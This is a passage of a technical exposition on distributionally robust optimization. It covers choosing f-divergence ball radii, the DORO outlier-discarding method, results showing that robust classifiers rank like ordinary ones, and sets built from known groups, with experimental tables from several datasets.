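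In the heuristic that needs no extra information, the user sorts the training data by outcome into five groups of equal size and holds out 20% of each. The user then trains models on the rest with many combinations of k and ρ, measures each model's loss on each of the five held-out sets, and keeps the combination whose highest loss across the five is lowest. In the simulation with two hidden groups, this reduced the minority's loss and raised the average loss very little.

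The other heuristic uses a small extra dataset from a group known to be harder than average, and picks the k and ρ with the lowest loss on it. To test it, Duchi and Namkoong simulated a continuum of groups, in which the multiple of the second input ran from 0.1 to 1 and low values were less common. With 100 extra observations from the middle of the range, the heuristic chose a model that also did well at the bottom of the range, and average performance was again only slightly worse. The sorting heuristic was more cautious than necessary in this simulation. With either heuristic, the formal guarantee covers only the distributions in the chosen ball.

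A user who knows the size of the smallest group that matters can calculate the radius from it. A distribution that covers only a group of share α has a likelihood ratio of 1/α inside the group and 0 outside, so its chi-squared divergence is ½(1/α − 1). For a 10% group this is 4.5. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives the radius as ½(1/α − 1)², which is 40.5 for the same group, much larger than necessary. The ball with the smaller radius also contains every distribution in the CVaR set at level α, because a cap of 1/α on the ratio keeps its average square at or below 1/α.

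In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, the size of the smallest group was a poor guide to choosing α. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, and measured accuracy in 16 overlapping groups. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, but the values of α that gave the best accuracy in the worst group were between 0.1 and 0.3. A ball large enough to guarantee protection for the smallest group put too much weight on too few examples.

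Choosing among trained models is also difficult. Zhai and colleagues selected the models with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. They also tried selecting without labels, for example by the lowest CVaR, and found no satisfactory rule. Needing labels for selection is a serious limitation, because much of the appeal of an f-divergence ball is that users don't have to specify the groups. When the radius is unknown, Levy and colleagues suggest using a penalty instead of a constraint and choosing λ by validation, but the validation data must still represent the shift of interest.

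### Does the future distribution lie in the ball?

The argument for training on the worst-case loss is that the future distribution lies in the ball and every distribution in the ball deserves protection, so the model with the lowest worst-case loss is the best choice. Each step has met objections.

The objection to the claim about the future is that nobody can check it in advance. A restricted ball around a sample of handwritten digits contains no typed digits at any radius, and on typed digits the robust model hardly improved on the ordinary one. Its error on the digit 6 rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. A larger radius would not have solved this, because it would only put more weight on unusual handwriting.

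The bound on the expected loss holds whenever the future losses could have come from some distribution in the ball, even if the people or images behind them are new, so the ball does not need to contain the future distribution exactly. Partial coverage can also help. With a typed share of 0.1%, a population of typed digits lay well outside the ball of radius 50, but the error still fell by about a seventh.

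This reply supports a weaker claim than the original guarantee. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to do better than ordinary training when the actual shift differs from the worst case. If the actual shift lies in the ball, the bound on the loss still holds, but the ordinary model may have a lower loss. A robust model is thus easier to justify when a large loss would be much more serious than a moderate one.

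### Does every distribution in the ball deserve protection?

Some distributions in the ball put most of their weight on mistakes in the data. Suppose the loss of 4 in the five-loss sample is a recording error and should have been 1. The error raises the mean from 1.4 to 2 and the chi-squared worst case at ρ = 0.25 by more, from 2.12 to 3, because the worst-case distribution doubles the weight of the wrong entry.

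Zhai and colleagues tested this effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and chi-squared training were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated as training continued. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples over five rounds, each time dropping the 200 with the highest loss under an ordinarily trained model. On the remaining data, robust training was stable and accurate. This alone is weak evidence that outliers caused the problem, since the procedure removes hard examples whether or not they are errors. They got stronger evidence by reversing a random 20% of the remaining labels, which barely affected ordinary training but made both robust methods much worse and less stable.

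Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses under the current model before computing the worst case. With ε = 0.2, this removes the loss of 4 from the five losses, and the worst case at ρ = 0.25 falls from 3 to 2.29. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group, in percent. CivilComments is a set of online comments to be labeled toxic or not.

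| Dataset | Ordinary | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Without discarding, robust training clearly beat ordinary training only on the faces, where average accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. The gain may also depend on the group labels used to select the model. During CVaR training, worst-group accuracy varied between passes through the data with a standard deviation of 21 points, compared with 9 for ordinary training. Selecting the model from the best pass helps more when accuracy varies this much, but a user without group labels could not identify that pass.

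Zhai and colleagues prove that minimizing the DORO objective gives a worst-case loss on clean data close to the lowest achievable. If the loss has a finite moment of order 2m, the remaining gap is of order ε^(1 − 1/(2m)) for CVaR and ε^(½ − 1/(2m)) for chi-squared, and no method can do better in general. Chi-squared is more sensitive to bad records, as a simple example shows. Suppose 1% of the records wrongly have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The mean is 0.01, the CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.10, and the chi-squared worst case at the matching radius of 4.5 is 0.31.

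The proof concerns the exact minimum of the objective, which the training procedure may not find. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the procedure has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean. This can happen when outliers have losses no larger than those of ordinary points. In 100 dimensions, a typical draw from a standard normal distribution lies about 10 units from the mean. If 5% of the data are outliers 9 units away, all in the same direction, their squared errors don't stand out, so DORO discards good points and the estimated mean moves by almost half a unit. The same paper argues that DORO's guarantees are weak when there is little or no distribution shift. For squared error under comparable conditions, they imply a parameter error of order ε^(1/4), while methods from robust statistics achieve ε^(3/4).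 At ε = 0.01, these are 0.32 and 0.03.

Discarding has a more basic limitation, because a high loss can come from either an error or a member of a neglected group. On CelebA the best ε was 0.005, and larger values eventually lowered the accuracy in the worst group. The smallest group had a share of only 0.008, so a slightly larger ε could have discarded it entirely. DORO helps only if the errors have higher losses than the people whom robust training should protect. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) develops a smoother form of aversion to uncertainty than strict worst-case training, finds that it still tends to overemphasize outliers, and adds a similar filter.

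Even with clean data, the ball contains implausible shifts, because it lets the inputs and the labels change together. In the earlier example, the loss is 0 or 1 and nothing about a person predicts which. Its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1, although no change in the mix of people could raise its average above 0.5.

The usual reply is to use a narrower set. Mandal's ball limits how far the distribution of people's characteristics can shift, while the effect of treatment on people with given characteristics stays the same. With such a set, the worst-case expected loss in the example is 0.5 at every radius. However, the user must then estimate the average loss or treatment effect for each kind of person, and most combinations of characteristics occur only once in the data. Mandal uses separate statistical models for this, which must be accurate for every distribution in the ball.

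### Does a lower worst-case loss mean a better model?

The strongest objection is that, in classification, ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, except that classifiers whose worst-case error is 1 are tied. This follows from a result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016), which proves that the worst-case error rate over any f-divergence ball rises with the ordinary error rate until it reaches 1. The worst-case probability of failure over a KL ball rises with the nominal probability in the same way.

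Suppose classifier A is wrong about every member of a group that makes up 10% of the population and right about everyone else. Classifier B is wrong about 12% of people, spread evenly over all groups. Over any f-divergence ball, A's worst-case error is no higher than B's. At a chi-squared radius of 0.889, for example, their worst-case errors are 50% and 55%. But if the group grows to half of the population, a shift of exactly this divergence, A's error rate is 50% and B's is still only 12%.

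Training normally replaces the error rate with a smoother loss, because the error rate is hard to minimize. Hu and colleagues show that the problem remains if the classifier can choose its prediction for each input separately. Suppose an input has the label "yes" with probability 0.7, but the robust classifier predicts "no". The label "yes" then has the higher loss, so the worst-case distribution gives it at least as much extra weight as "no". Its probability at that input is still at least 0.7, so switching the prediction to "yes" would lower the worst-case loss. The robust classifier therefore makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the original distribution. The theorem covers the common losses that treat the labels symmetrically, and requires a differentiable generator.

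For models with limited flexibility, Hu and colleagues prove that any solution of robust training is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, because the worst-case weight of an example increases with its loss. With a KL ball, the weight is proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). If λ is 1, robust training with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the prediction is correct, has the same solution as ordinary training with the exponential loss e^(−m). For a badly wrong prediction with m = −5, the logistic loss is 5 and the exponential loss is 148. Minimizing the steeper loss still targets the most accurate classifier for the training distribution, but it is much more sensitive to outliers.

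Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight public datasets, using a KL ball of radius 0.5. Robust training gave a higher ordinary error than standard training on all eight, although the difference on one was only 0.1 points. By their theorem, the robust models therefore also had a higher worst-case error over the ball, even though they achieved the lowest worst-case value of the smoother loss they trained on.

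There are two replies to these results. The first is that not every application judges a model by its error rate. In regression the training loss and the measure of success can be the same, as in the crime experiment, and Hu and colleagues accept that robust training can work there if the data have no outliers. The same holds where the predicted probabilities matter, which fits the larger gains that Levy and colleagues found in logarithmic loss. The second reply is that a model with limited flexibility cannot make the best prediction for every input, so a steeper loss can change which examples it gets right, as with the lower error rates on typed digits and the hardest dog breeds. Those results show that robust training can improve accuracy in a hard group, but the theorems give no reason to expect this in general, and the COMPAS results went the other way.

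### Sets built from known groups

Hu and colleagues propose a narrower set in which only the proportions of known groups can change, while the distribution within each group stays fixed. Everyone in a group then has the same likelihood ratio. The calculation averages the loss within each group, then applies the usual worst-case formula with the groups as the outcomes. For chi-squared and a small radius, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the loss between groups. In the earlier example, the worst-case errors of A and B at a radius of 0.889 become 50% and 12%, so B is now the better choice.

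In the experiments, the groups were the labels, so the set covered changes in label frequencies. The table gives the error in percent for five of the eight datasets, first on data like the training data and then under the worst such change within a KL radius of 0.5.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Ball | Groups | Ordinary model, worst shift | Ball, worst shift | Groups, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
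| Blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

Training on groups usually reduced the error under the shift and raised it without one. The test favoured this method, because the shifts came from the same set used in its training. Under these shifts, the ball did better than ordinary training on two of the eight datasets, the same on one and worse on five. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating the average error and the spread between groups on held-out data, then choosing the radius according to the preferred trade-off between them.

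Later work often trains on a worst-case loss. Mandal describes a method by Sagawa and co-workers that minimizes the highest loss among known groups, and notes their finding that the gains carry over to new data only with strong regularization. Mandal's own version for treatment rules has a sampling error of order √(k log k / n) for k groups, so more groups require more data for the same accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe a method for language models that trains on the worst-case mixture of several preference datasets.

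All of these methods require someone to define the groups and label the training data by group. If the groups are age bands, the set doesn't protect people in a region with poor data unless the region's problems also show up as differences between age bands. An f-divergence ball over individuals would cover the region without labels, as long as the region's share of the data is large enough for the radius. But it would also cover every other collection of people with high losses, including people whose records are wrong.
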